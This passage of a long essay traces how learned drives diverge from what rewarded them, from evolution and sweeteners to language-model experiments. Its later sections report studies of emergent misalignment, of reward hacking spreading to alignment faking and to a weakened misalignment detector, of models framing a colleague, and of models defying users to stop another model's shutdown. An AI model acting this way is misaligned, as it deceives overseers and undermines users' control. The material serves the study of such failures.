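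Some evidence of this kind already exists. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company afterwards, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech identified a different set of hypothalamic cells that helps control mating. These findings count against the most minimal accounts, at least for mice. We don't yet know whether compassion also has its own circuit.

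### Machines with other drives

Byrnes studies social instincts because he expects engineers eventually to build machines that learn as brains do. They would then have to write the steering part themselves. *Two subsystems* sorts the drives they might include into three groups:

- **Drives needed for intelligence.** These probably include curiosity, and perhaps a pull towards human speech and activity. Without such a pull, a curious machine might study the shapes of clouds for ever.
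- **Other human drives.** These include the social instincts, as well as disgust, awe and the fear of spiders.
- **Drives that no animal has.** An engineer could reward a machine whenever a certain bank balance rises.

Byrnes argues that social instincts aren't needed for intelligence because some people he calls high-functioning sociopaths lack many of them. They can explain what honour requires and carry out elaborate plans, but they aren't motivated by honour. Engineers in a hurry would therefore include curiosity and a reward for the task, and leave out compassion, which nobody knows how to build. The machine would learn about human kindness as it learned about everything else, without coming to value it. If he is right, engineers would have to design kindness in or secure it some other way.

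The best-supported claim in this argument is that different drives lead to different values. Yoshida and Man's agents let a hungry partner starve until the designers made the partner's hunger count partly as the agents' own. The example of sociopaths is weaker, because Byrnes grants that they have some social instincts. He also expects machines with alien drives to try to escape human control as soon as they can. That doesn't follow from the brain theory alone, because it also depends on how far ahead such machines plan and what else they value, as with Omohundro's chess robot.

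Copying the human circuit would not be safe either. A machine with Anna's circuit would enjoy Carl's fall. Engineers might fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" for everyone, but the machine could still learn to avoid noticing people in pain. Byrnes also points out that sympathy alone gives people some motive to cheer others up against their will, for instance by slipping antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks the wish for approval usually restrains this motive. But he doesn't necessarily want machines to seek status, so engineers would have to choose carefully which instincts to copy.

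### Culture, imitation and language models

Some readers think Byrnes gives culture too small a role. Children absorb grammar and many assumptions about the world from the people around them, apparently without being rewarded for each one. They might absorb kindness the same way, by taking it to be how people normally behave.

Byrnes replies that people imitate because they want to. A child who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard may go to the same cupboard because the child already wanted an apple. A teenager may take up skateboarding because the popular pupils do it, and in that case the wish to imitate comes from a social instinct. Byrnes also points out that there is no culture where people are kind merely because cruelty has never occurred to them. People choose how to treat each other based on what they want.

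This is a good answer to the suggestion that culture could replace innate drives. It still leaves culture a large role, because an instinct to copy admired people doesn't specify what those people do. Two children with the same instincts could learn generosity in one town and feuding in another.

Pretraining makes language models imitate human writing, whether or not they have a drive to imitate. A model could therefore learn kind or spiteful behavior from that writing without having any social drive. Byrnes's argument about missing drives applies more directly to machines that learn mainly from reward.

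Byrnes doesn't claim to have explained language models. According to an essay in Asterisk, he thinks they won't lead to true general intelligence, and that researchers will eventually turn to something more like the brain, which learns continuously and has a steering part. Many AI researchers disagree. If they are right, according to the essay, we can learn little about AI safety from his model of the brain.

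## Contraception and sweeteners: drives that part from what selected them

Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness, a desire for sex and a readiness to love children. Many people now use contraception, or drink cola sweetened with something that contains no energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat these habits as a warning about AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

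1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who want sex, sweetness and children they can love. Hardly anyone wants inclusive fitness itself.
3. For most of human history these wants led to surviving offspring anyway. Then people invented modern contraceptives and sucralose, an artificial sweetener, and could satisfy the wants without the result.
4. Engineers who train an AI also select for one kind of result, and they don't choose the inner workings that produce it.
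5. So the AI may come to want things that merely accompanied that result in training, and nobody may notice until it can do far more than it could then.

Yudkowsky made the evolutionary argument in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences. He asked why nobody is born wanting reproductive fitness, since he could easily imagine such a creature. It would eat because it had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and it would give up sweets once they became harmful. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but would kill themselves once they used more of the family's resources than they contributed.

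Yudkowsky gave two reasons why selection didn't give animals the single goal of fitness. First, early brains couldn't have used it, because no animal can work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. A pleasant taste rewards the animal immediately. Second, these rewards were already in place by the time human ancestors could plan. Planning how to get more sugar and sex took a fairly small change to the brain, but replacing every reward with one concept of fitness would have meant rebuilding the brain, which selection can't do. Yudkowsky wrote that a single goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". He was glad that it did, and he didn't mention AI.

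He and Soares apply the idea to machines in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that engineers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, and can only train on outward signs, such as whether people approve of its answers. An AI with more power than it had in training might drug people to make them express happiness, or it might want something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

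SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the book's point that selection for eating energy-rich food left people preferring ice cream to honeyed, salted bear fat, which has more calories. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that the gap between what people pursued and what kept them healthy was small in the ancestral environment but became large once technology could produce Oreos and Doritos.

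The book's conclusion is stronger than the fifth step above. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will almost certainly fail to produce drives that stay in line with human welfare, and that the drives that do appear will be as hard to foresee as a peacock's tail. All five steps could be true even if this conclusion is false.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Some critics reject the first premise. They say that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and isn't something that selection aims at.

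Suppose a breeder who prefers pale moths has 100 pale moths and 100 dark ones. She breeds from all the pale ones and half the dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves 4 offspring. The average fitness is then 100 × 4 / 100 = 4 for pale moths and 50 × 4 / 100 = 2 for dark moths. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and these fitness values only measure how much she favoured it. They would change if her taste changed. Fitness changed in a similar way among wild moths in England, where soot made dark moths harder for birds to see until the air grew cleaner.

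Simplicia, the optimist in a fictional dialogue called *The Standard Analogy*, makes much the same complaint, arguing that it is more natural to say a dairy farmer breeds cows for milk than to insist the farmer is "really" breeding them for fitness. By that standard, selection shaped people to mate, gather food, make allies and avoid disease, and people still do all of these things.

Contraception is a weak example for a related reason. A couple who stop at two children may be weighing the same desires that their ancestors weighed. People limited their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers, since children are more of a burden to foragers and farmers can put them to work. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce children who survived, because somebody also had to want to look after them.

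Sucralose is harder to explain away. A liking for sweetness helped our ancestors because sweet foods contained energy, but someone who drinks diet cola gets only the sweetness. The engineering equivalent would be a machine that pursued exactly what had earned its score without achieving the score's purpose. The first premise should therefore say that selection favoured many traits, each because it raised fitness at the time. The rest of the argument still works with that change, though it loses the dramatic picture of selection pursuing a single goal for aeons and missing it completely.

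### Does a large population count as success?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an online essay, accepts fitness as the target and argues that evolution hit it. It estimates that humans have been more than ten thousand times as successful by this measure as a typical great ape species. If intelligence commonly led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out that way.

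One reader replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even while the population shrinks, rather than favouring large populations. The reader's example was a gene that slightly helps its carriers and slightly harms everyone. To use invented numbers, suppose each individual starts with 1.1 offspring, carriers have 0.1 more, and everyone's total falls by 0.3 times the share of the population that carries the gene.

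| Share carrying the gene | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Half | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.9 | – |

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone, and from then on the population falls by a tenth each generation. Population size is therefore a poor test of whether people do what selection favours. People also pass up obvious chances to spread their genes. For example, few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks.

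The essay is still right that drives can differ from fitness without ruining the result, since such drives have supported an enormous growth in human numbers. Selection also continues after the two diverge. If some people want children more than others, and the difference is partly heritable, the desire will tend to spread. Engineers can similarly retrain an AI that has gone wrong, but only if they notice the problem while they still control it.

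### Genomes and networks

Quintin Pope's objection rests on the fact that evolution shapes a genome, while engineers train a network directly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in 20 years, and selection can't correct any of them as they happen. Engineers, by contrast, choose the data for every update a network makes.

Pope concludes that modern people learn their tastes from the beginning in the modern environment, rather than bringing them from the savannah. A child in a city where ice cream is available eats some, gets a reward and comes to like it. To repeat evolution's result, Pope says, engineers would have to build a learner whose reward left out their aims, give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and then let it run without supervision.

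Simplicia adds that selection gives very sparse guidance, since its only signal is which genes spread. Engineers can correct a model on billions of separate examples, which makes strange drives much less likely.

This is a serious objection, but adjusting the whole network doesn't guarantee the intended goal either. Langosco and colleagues' simulated mouse still learned to run to the corner instead of the cheese. Choosing the data helps if engineers think to separate what they want from whatever usually comes with it. Doomimir, the pessimist in the dialogue, also replies that it is no surprise that trained models seem well behaved, because engineers have trained them to seem good to people.

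Selection was also limited because nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so no ancestor could have been thinking of it when rewarded. Engineers don't face this limit with language models, which learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean during pretraining. Later rewards could strengthen those concepts, but won't necessarily do so. People who study evolution understand fitness without making it their goal, but they learned the idea after they already had many other desires, and nothing rewarded them for pursuing it.

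### Dogs and hens

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to machine training than natural selection is, because a breeder has a purpose and controls the animals' surroundings. Dogs are an encouraging example, since they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Simplicia expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as friendliness, the dogs would stay roughly friendly even after they became smarter than us.

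Doomimir answers with two cases where selective breeding produced traits the breeders didn't intend. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Researchers who selected insects for small populations might have expected insects that bred less, but they got insects that ate larvae.

A hen can become the top layer in her coop by laying more eggs or by bullying the others, and the breeders' rule rewarded both. If the breeders had selected whole coops by their total number of eggs, a bully would have gained much less. Similarly, when Floreano and colleagues selected whole groups of robots as parents, even unrelated robots evolved honest signals.

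Breeders can therefore get roughly what they select for if they consider the other ways an animal could score well. But breeding is still an indirect way to shape a mind, because breeders change only the genome and have to work mostly with existing variation. A dog's devotion to its owner also falls short of a wish for people to flourish, since a superintelligent dog might decide that it could design a better owner.

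### Two readings of a diet cola

The selection version of the analogy compares AI training with natural selection, while the lifetime version compares it with one person's learning. The two versions give different explanations of why someone drinks diet cola.

In the selection version, the training target was fitness but the drinker wants sweetness, so the learner ended up with a different aim from the one it was trained on. In the lifetime version, the drinker was rewarded for sweetness and wants sweetness, so the learner's aim matches its reward. Any mistake was in rewarding a taste instead of the energy that usually came with it. Contraception works the same way, since sex is rewarding whether or not anyone conceives.

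Engineers would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If learners pick up aims of their own, a better reward may not help much. If they pursue what earned reward, engineers should check whether their scoring rewards answers that aren't useful, much as sucralose tastes sweet without supplying calories.

The lifetime version fits both examples more closely and withstands the objections better. It doesn't depend on whether fitness was a target or whether a large population counts as success, because reward circuits exist and respond to particular things. Pope's objection is an argument for preferring the lifetime version. But a learner's values aren't a copy of its rewards, as people who avoid heroin and the mouse that ran to the corner both show.

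### A designer called Ev

A thought experiment from an online discussion keeps the lifetime version but replaces natural selection with an intelligent designer called Ev, who lived on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted to make humans with high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and then wrote their reward function piece by piece. She made injury painful so that they would avoid it, made sweet food rewarding, especially when they were hungry, and gave them an urge to explore. She tested the design on the savannah, adjusted it until it worked, and left.

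Much of what people do today would be hard to predict from the selection pressures that shaped their drives. Some people refuse to walk under ladders, or care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others satisfy the urge to explore by playing video games indoors. And some dislike their evolved hunger so much that they take a drug to reduce it.

Ev has a purpose, so the objection that fitness was never anyone's target doesn't apply to her. She also writes rewards for creatures that learn within a lifetime, as engineers would for a machine. Rewarding fitness alone might not have worked better for her, since the best reward in Singh and colleagues' simulations also differed from fitness. The thought experiment still illustrates how a designer can have a good reason for every reward, test the whole design, and yet fail to foresee what the learners will do once they can transform their surroundings.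 The appetite drug adds a further worry, because the people who take it are acting on some of their values to change a drive that she installed.

Much of the strangeness disappears, though. Ev might never have predicted cola, but she would recognise the people drinking it, who still like sweet things, avoid pain and mostly love their children. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilised ones would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have, but he thinks the same aliens would predict that today's language models will care about things we have no words for. Ev's story can't settle that disagreement, because it is about humans, whose tastes naturally seem reasonable to us.

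The story also depends on her leaving. If she had stayed, she could have revised the reward for sweetness when the first sweetener appeared. The story is therefore a better warning about machines that act and invent unsupervised for long periods than about machines whose makers keep checking and correcting them.

### Acquired preferences without inherent values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses evolution to reach almost the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares. He builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, a mechanism inside an organism that does natural selection's work in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Organisms have many such mechanisms, with no single score combining them, and later ones refine or correct earlier ones. Each can make mistakes, as when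 a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous, but selection removes animals whose mechanisms make them systematically.

In Heylighen's view these mechanisms all serve a body that has to keep rebuilding itself or die. A language model has no such body and doesn't act to keep itself running, so he says it has "acquired preferences" from human text and feedback but no "inherent values". It also lacks the drive for dominance that competition produced in animals, because people select AI systems for being useful to them. He expects these systems to be submissive, and worries more that they will flatter people who have delusions and make the delusions worse.

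Heylighen is right that we can't infer a lust for power from fluent speech, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on one. They compare a dangerous AI to people who clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and who bear the orangutans no ill will. Heylighen's worry about flattery also fits the fifth step of their argument. Engineers hope to get useful answers by rewarding ones that please people, but flattery can please without being useful.

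Heylighen thinks a language model wouldn't do monstrous things to reach an innocent goal, because it produces plausible continuations and was trained on text by people who mostly respect ordinary morality. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. But human writing also includes many crime novels, so a plausible continuation can also describe a murder. The condemnation is also weaker evidence of what the model would do as an agent with a task to finish than of what it writes about murder.

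He also argues that a machine devoted to one goal would be paralysed by the number of possibilities. With about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. Yet chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of them. A machine with a single goal would need good shortcuts, but it wouldn't need to consider everything.

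The distinction between acquired and inherent may also matter less than Heylighen supposes. Values, as defined at the start, are always acquired, including a child's love for its caregiver. If a language model's preferences persist when its circumstances and instructions change, they are values too, even if it has no body to protect.

### The argument without evolution

In 2026 a critic on an AI safety forum proposed dropping the evolutionary comparison entirely. The critic argued that broad analogies should carry little weight now that researchers can test trained systems directly. Similarly, nobody who knew who was fighting a particular war, and how, would estimate its casualties by averaging all past wars.

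The critic also thought that instilling an abstract goal is much harder for natural selection than for AI engineers. A genome would have to make every brain that grew from it adopt the same goal, whatever surroundings it developed in, while engineers train one particular network. On this view, selection's failure is weak evidence that engineers will fail.

A reader answered that the underlying argument never needed evolution. Good results in training don't tell us how a system achieves them, so they don't tell us what it will do in conditions that training didn't include. A menu with invented scores shows why:

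| Food | Sweetness | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Ripe fruit | 6 | 5 |
| Honey | 9 | 9 |
| Diet cola | 10 | 0 |

When the menu has only the first three foods, "choose the sweetest" and "choose the most energy" always pick the same food. A designer who rewarded energy therefore couldn't tell which rule the learner was following, as in the maze where every door was red. Rewarding a behaviour strengthens whatever produced it, and several different tendencies could have done that, so the learner doesn't automatically adopt the reward as its goal. This conclusion holds up against all the objections, and even the 2026 critic accepts a weak form of it.

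The learner's goal need not be alien or hostile. A learner that values sweetness ranks leaves, fruit and honey just as the designer would, and goes wrong only when it meets diet cola. If training had included diet cola, the reward would have favoured valuing energy instead.

Doomimir's case for disaster must therefore also assume that the target is extremely narrow. He supposes that a future worth having might take 100 bits to specify. A goal picked at random would then succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) attempts. But training doesn't pick goals at random. Simplicia also doubts that a near miss would lose everything. A good approximation of a lost Shakespeare play, for example, would still be worth having. Contraception and sweeteners can't settle this disagreement, because they show that drives can diverge from their targets but not how far a machine's would diverge.

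## Language models: traits that no one specified

Researchers can run experiments on language models to study how far a trained machine drifts from what its makers rewarded. They train a model on one narrow task, then check what else has changed.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security hole, without comment or warning. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

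The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used another AI model to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or otherwise harmful. They included claims that AI should enslave humans. None of the original GPT-4o's answers to these questions were misaligned. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment.

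Training on insecure code isn't enough to cause broad misalignment. When the team trained another model on the same code but had the user explicitly ask for security holes, for example to use in teaching, that model did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model trained on secure code, or one trained to comply with harmful requests.

In the teaching version, the model was trained to write the same code, and only the situation was different. Slipping a security hole into a customer's program deceives someone who relies on the programmer, while writing the same program for a class is doing what the teacher asked. Betley and colleagues suggest that what spread to other subjects was the apparent intent behind the answers.

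They got a similar effect by training on number sequences instead of code. A model instructed to be evil had written the sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The team removed the instructions before training on the sequences. The resulting model was most misaligned when a question had the same format as the training examples.

Betley and colleagues describe these models' misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that praises tyranny in one answer and recommends something dangerous in the next isn't obviously working towards anything, so it may only appear to be motivated by malice.

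### Characters learned from text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature stands for by finding the passages that activate it most. The team, which worked at OpenAI, trained its autoencoder on the model's activity during pretraining text and obtained about 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

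1. They put 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature to the original model's activity to see whether it would start giving harmful answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they would stop.
3. They looked up the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

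The strongest of the ten features, which the team named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less harmful. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

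Pretraining could explain why such features exist. A model predicts the next line of a novel better if it can detect that a villain is speaking and has learned how villains talk. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the villain feature, because that makes bad answers more probable. But the feature also represents the villain's views on marriage, money and government, so a model trained to write bad code starts expressing those views too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and then how that person would behave elsewhere.

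A language model had written most of the bad answers on instruction, so the fine-tuned model might have learned its malicious behavior from traces of that instruction in the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning. They took o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and rewarded it for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. A reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning it sometimes referred to itself as a character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

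### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad code could satisfy its training by learning only to write bad code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why it learns to be bad in general instead. They found that the general solution is easier to reach and to keep. They also noted that experts in an earlier survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

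*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the same work, reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did little to prevent the broader misalignment. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with fewer than that it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broader misalignment well.

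To get a model that was bad only at medicine, the team had to penalise it for answering questions on other subjects differently from the original model. This is rather like moving the cheese in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, because it adds cases where the two lessons lead to different behaviour. The penalised model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

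So a model can learn the narrow lesson, but the general one fitted the training examples better with smaller changes to the model's parameters, and random noise in those parameters damaged it less. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

It seems odd that being bad at everything should fit medical examples better than being bad at medicine. In the discussion under the update, one of the researchers suggested a reason that depends on how training measures error:

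loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the training answer)

A narrowly bad model must first recognise that a question is medical, and the formula punishes a confident mistake heavily. Here are two models with invented numbers:

- **General.** It gives every bad answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.
- **Narrow.** It gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 on nine questions out of ten, but fails to recognise the tenth as medical and gives it only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 4.61 ≈ 0.66.

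The narrow model gives the bad answers a higher average probability than the general model does (0.72 against 0.6), but its loss is still greater, so training would favour the general model. A reader doubted this because language models are very good at recognising medical questions and should seldom misidentify them. The researcher had offered the idea only as a possibility.

Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't explain why a model has a convenient general notion of badness. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution influences the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one does. That suggests the distinction between good and bad characters was already important for predicting text before fine-tuning.

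### Doubts about the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning doesn't turn a model into a villain. For hundreds of ordinary prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the harmful training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

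An evil character would be expected to behave harmfully on every topic, and models simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harm (correlations averaged −0.08). Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting bad medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

One result fits poorly with the persona account. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its activity that went with misalignment cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both models had adopted the same evil character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

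These results count against a single villainous character taking over the model completely, but they don't rule out several characters, each more active when a question resembles the training data. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that different bad datasets strengthened different mixtures of features, and that insecure code had the most unusual mixture. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets on eight kinds of misbehaviour. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, which a single percentage, like the 20% for GPT-4o, doesn't show.

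Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misaligned answers had almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than fine-tuning on secure code did.

The first results in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) seemed to confirm this with a smaller model. The team trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples appeared to cure it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The study covered one model and mostly one subject, so it doesn't overturn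 the result with GPT-4o, but later studies of repair will need to check for the same flaw.

If a few hundred examples really can remove the hostility, it is a weak sort of value. A brief period of training on correct code removed most of GPT-4o's hostility, whereas a gosling that imprints on the wrong animal follows it for life.

### From cheating to sabotage

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but a model may learn to cheat during ordinary training. When engineers score a model's code by running tests on it, a model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

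In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. Although they had never trained it to deceive anyone, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend that it shared its makers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

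Further training with human ratings only partly helped. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work.

This looks more like pursuit of a goal than the scattered hostility of the insecure-code models does. Weakening the detector and lying about its aims would both make the model's misbehaviour harder to find, and James's test is whether different actions serve the same end. But stories about machines that deceive their makers also combine these actions, so a model could produce them by following a familiar plot.

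Wang and colleagues found a milder version at OpenAI. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks gave no misaligned answers in their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to repeat the Anthropic experiment with models that anyone can download (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The team described the cheats to some models in the prompt and asked those models not to use them. Other models learned about the cheats from invented articles in an earlier stage of training. Because of a mistake in the set-up, a third group got both the prompt and the articles. The team then ran six tests of misalignment on the models that learned to cheat.

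| Where the models learned of the cheats | Average over the six tests | Result on the test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt (the four most misaligned runs) | 4.0–6.4% | 4–27% |
| Invented articles (four runs) | 5.7–12.8% | 15–65% |
| Both (four runs) | 2.3–14.8% | 0–71% |

The overall rates are low, and one test accounts for much of them. In the run that averaged 14.8% across six tests, the rate for framing a colleague was 71%, which contributed about 11.8 points to the average. The other five tests together contributed 3 points.

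*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses a version of the same test. The model plays a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading, and with it the assistant's influence, if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. The model can fabricate a violation and blame someone. This is very close to betrayal, and the scenario rewards it, as the last round of a repeated game rewards betrayal.

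The British team found that cheating spreads to other misbehaviour in some models and barely does in others. In the group that got both sources of information, the largest model's score even fell. These models differ from Claude, and the team didn't know the details of Anthropic's training. The team also used a stricter judge, because the original tests had counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misalignment. Any of these differences could explain the lower rates.

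Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The model became clearly more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did.

### What permission changes

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the deception and sabotage, while strict warnings against cheating increased them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now gives Claude this kind of permission during training, as a safeguard in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

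A model that has permission to cheat still cheats, but the cheating doesn't spread to its other behaviour, much as people can bluff at poker without becoming liars at home. The reason may be the same as in the case of the insecure code written for teaching. Both models got the same reward for the same trick, but one was disobeying instructions and the other was following them. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, as Turner supposed, it strengthened something like defiance in the first model and something like compliance in the second.

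The evidence from other laboratories is mixed. Jose and Stastny found that Llama models given permission to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings on a model a tenth of the size, and the highest rates on two of their tests came from prompts meant to prevent the spread. This second result is weaker evidence, because they ran each wording only once, while Jose and Stastny trained five models for each condition. But it suggests that permission may not help every model.

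Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They wrote about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults, and trained the model on them before rewarding it for cheating. The documents seemed to work, because the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

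A model's statements about cheating therefore do not reliably predict what it will learn from cheating. A language model may have learned from millions of older texts that people who cheat are dishonest, and 56,000 new texts did not undo that association.

### Protecting another model

Some of the models' unrequested behaviour looks like loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Each had a task from a user and some information about its past dealings with another model. All eight sometimes acted against the user's instructions to prevent the other model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to protect it. They did this more often when the other model had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also did it for models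 they recognised as uncooperative.

Imitation of human loyalty would explain why the models treated cooperative and uncooperative partners differently. People stand by those who have helped them, as the flycatchers did when they chose which neighbours to defend, and human writing is full of examples. The models also protected partners who had earned no loyalty, which fits this explanation less well, but people sometimes do that too, so it doesn't rule the explanation out.

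An aversion to harm could explain those cases more simply. Companies fine-tune their models to avoid hurting people, and a model may carry this over to another model if it treats shutdown as something like death. If so, the partner's record shouldn't matter so much, unless the model also judges it worse to harm a helpful partner. The same fine-tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, and it isn't clear why the aversion to harm should so often override those instructions.

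The scenario may also have suggested the behaviour. A writer who mentions that two characters have worked together and then puts one in danger usually wants readers to expect a rescue. A model trained to continue text could be writing that rescue, and a friendly history would be a stronger cue for it than a hostile one. This would explain the whole pattern even if the model had no concern for its partner. The behaviour could still be harmful, because a model working in a company might come across the same cues in its email.

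Changing the scenario would help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell the model that the shutdown is brief and that its partner will resume unharmed, which should change the model's behavior if its motive is aversion to harm. They could surround the shared history with irrelevant details, which should weaken the effect of a narrative cue more than the effect of loyalty. They could also replace the partner with a valuable file. If models defended the file as often as the partner, loyalty would be an unlikely explanation.

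The result doesn't yet amount to attachment. To show a preference like the voles', a model would have to choose a former partner over a newcomer with an equally good record, and the preference would have to last. The researchers supplied the history as information, and nothing suggests that a model would look for its partner once that information was gone.

### Selecting a trait or building one

The robots that turned off their lights near food started from random genes, so selection had to build the habit. Harlow's monkeys did not learn about mothers from text. A language model, by contrast, has already processed many descriptions of betrayal, devotion, envy and revenge before its reward training starts. A simple reward signal may only need to strengthen one of these patterns.

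A similar difference applies to the moth breeder. Because she already had pale and dark moths in her cages, she could make the population much paler in one generation by choosing which ones bred. If all her moths had been dark, she would have had to wait for a pale mutant. The same rule would have selected an existing colour in the first case and helped to produce a new one in the second.

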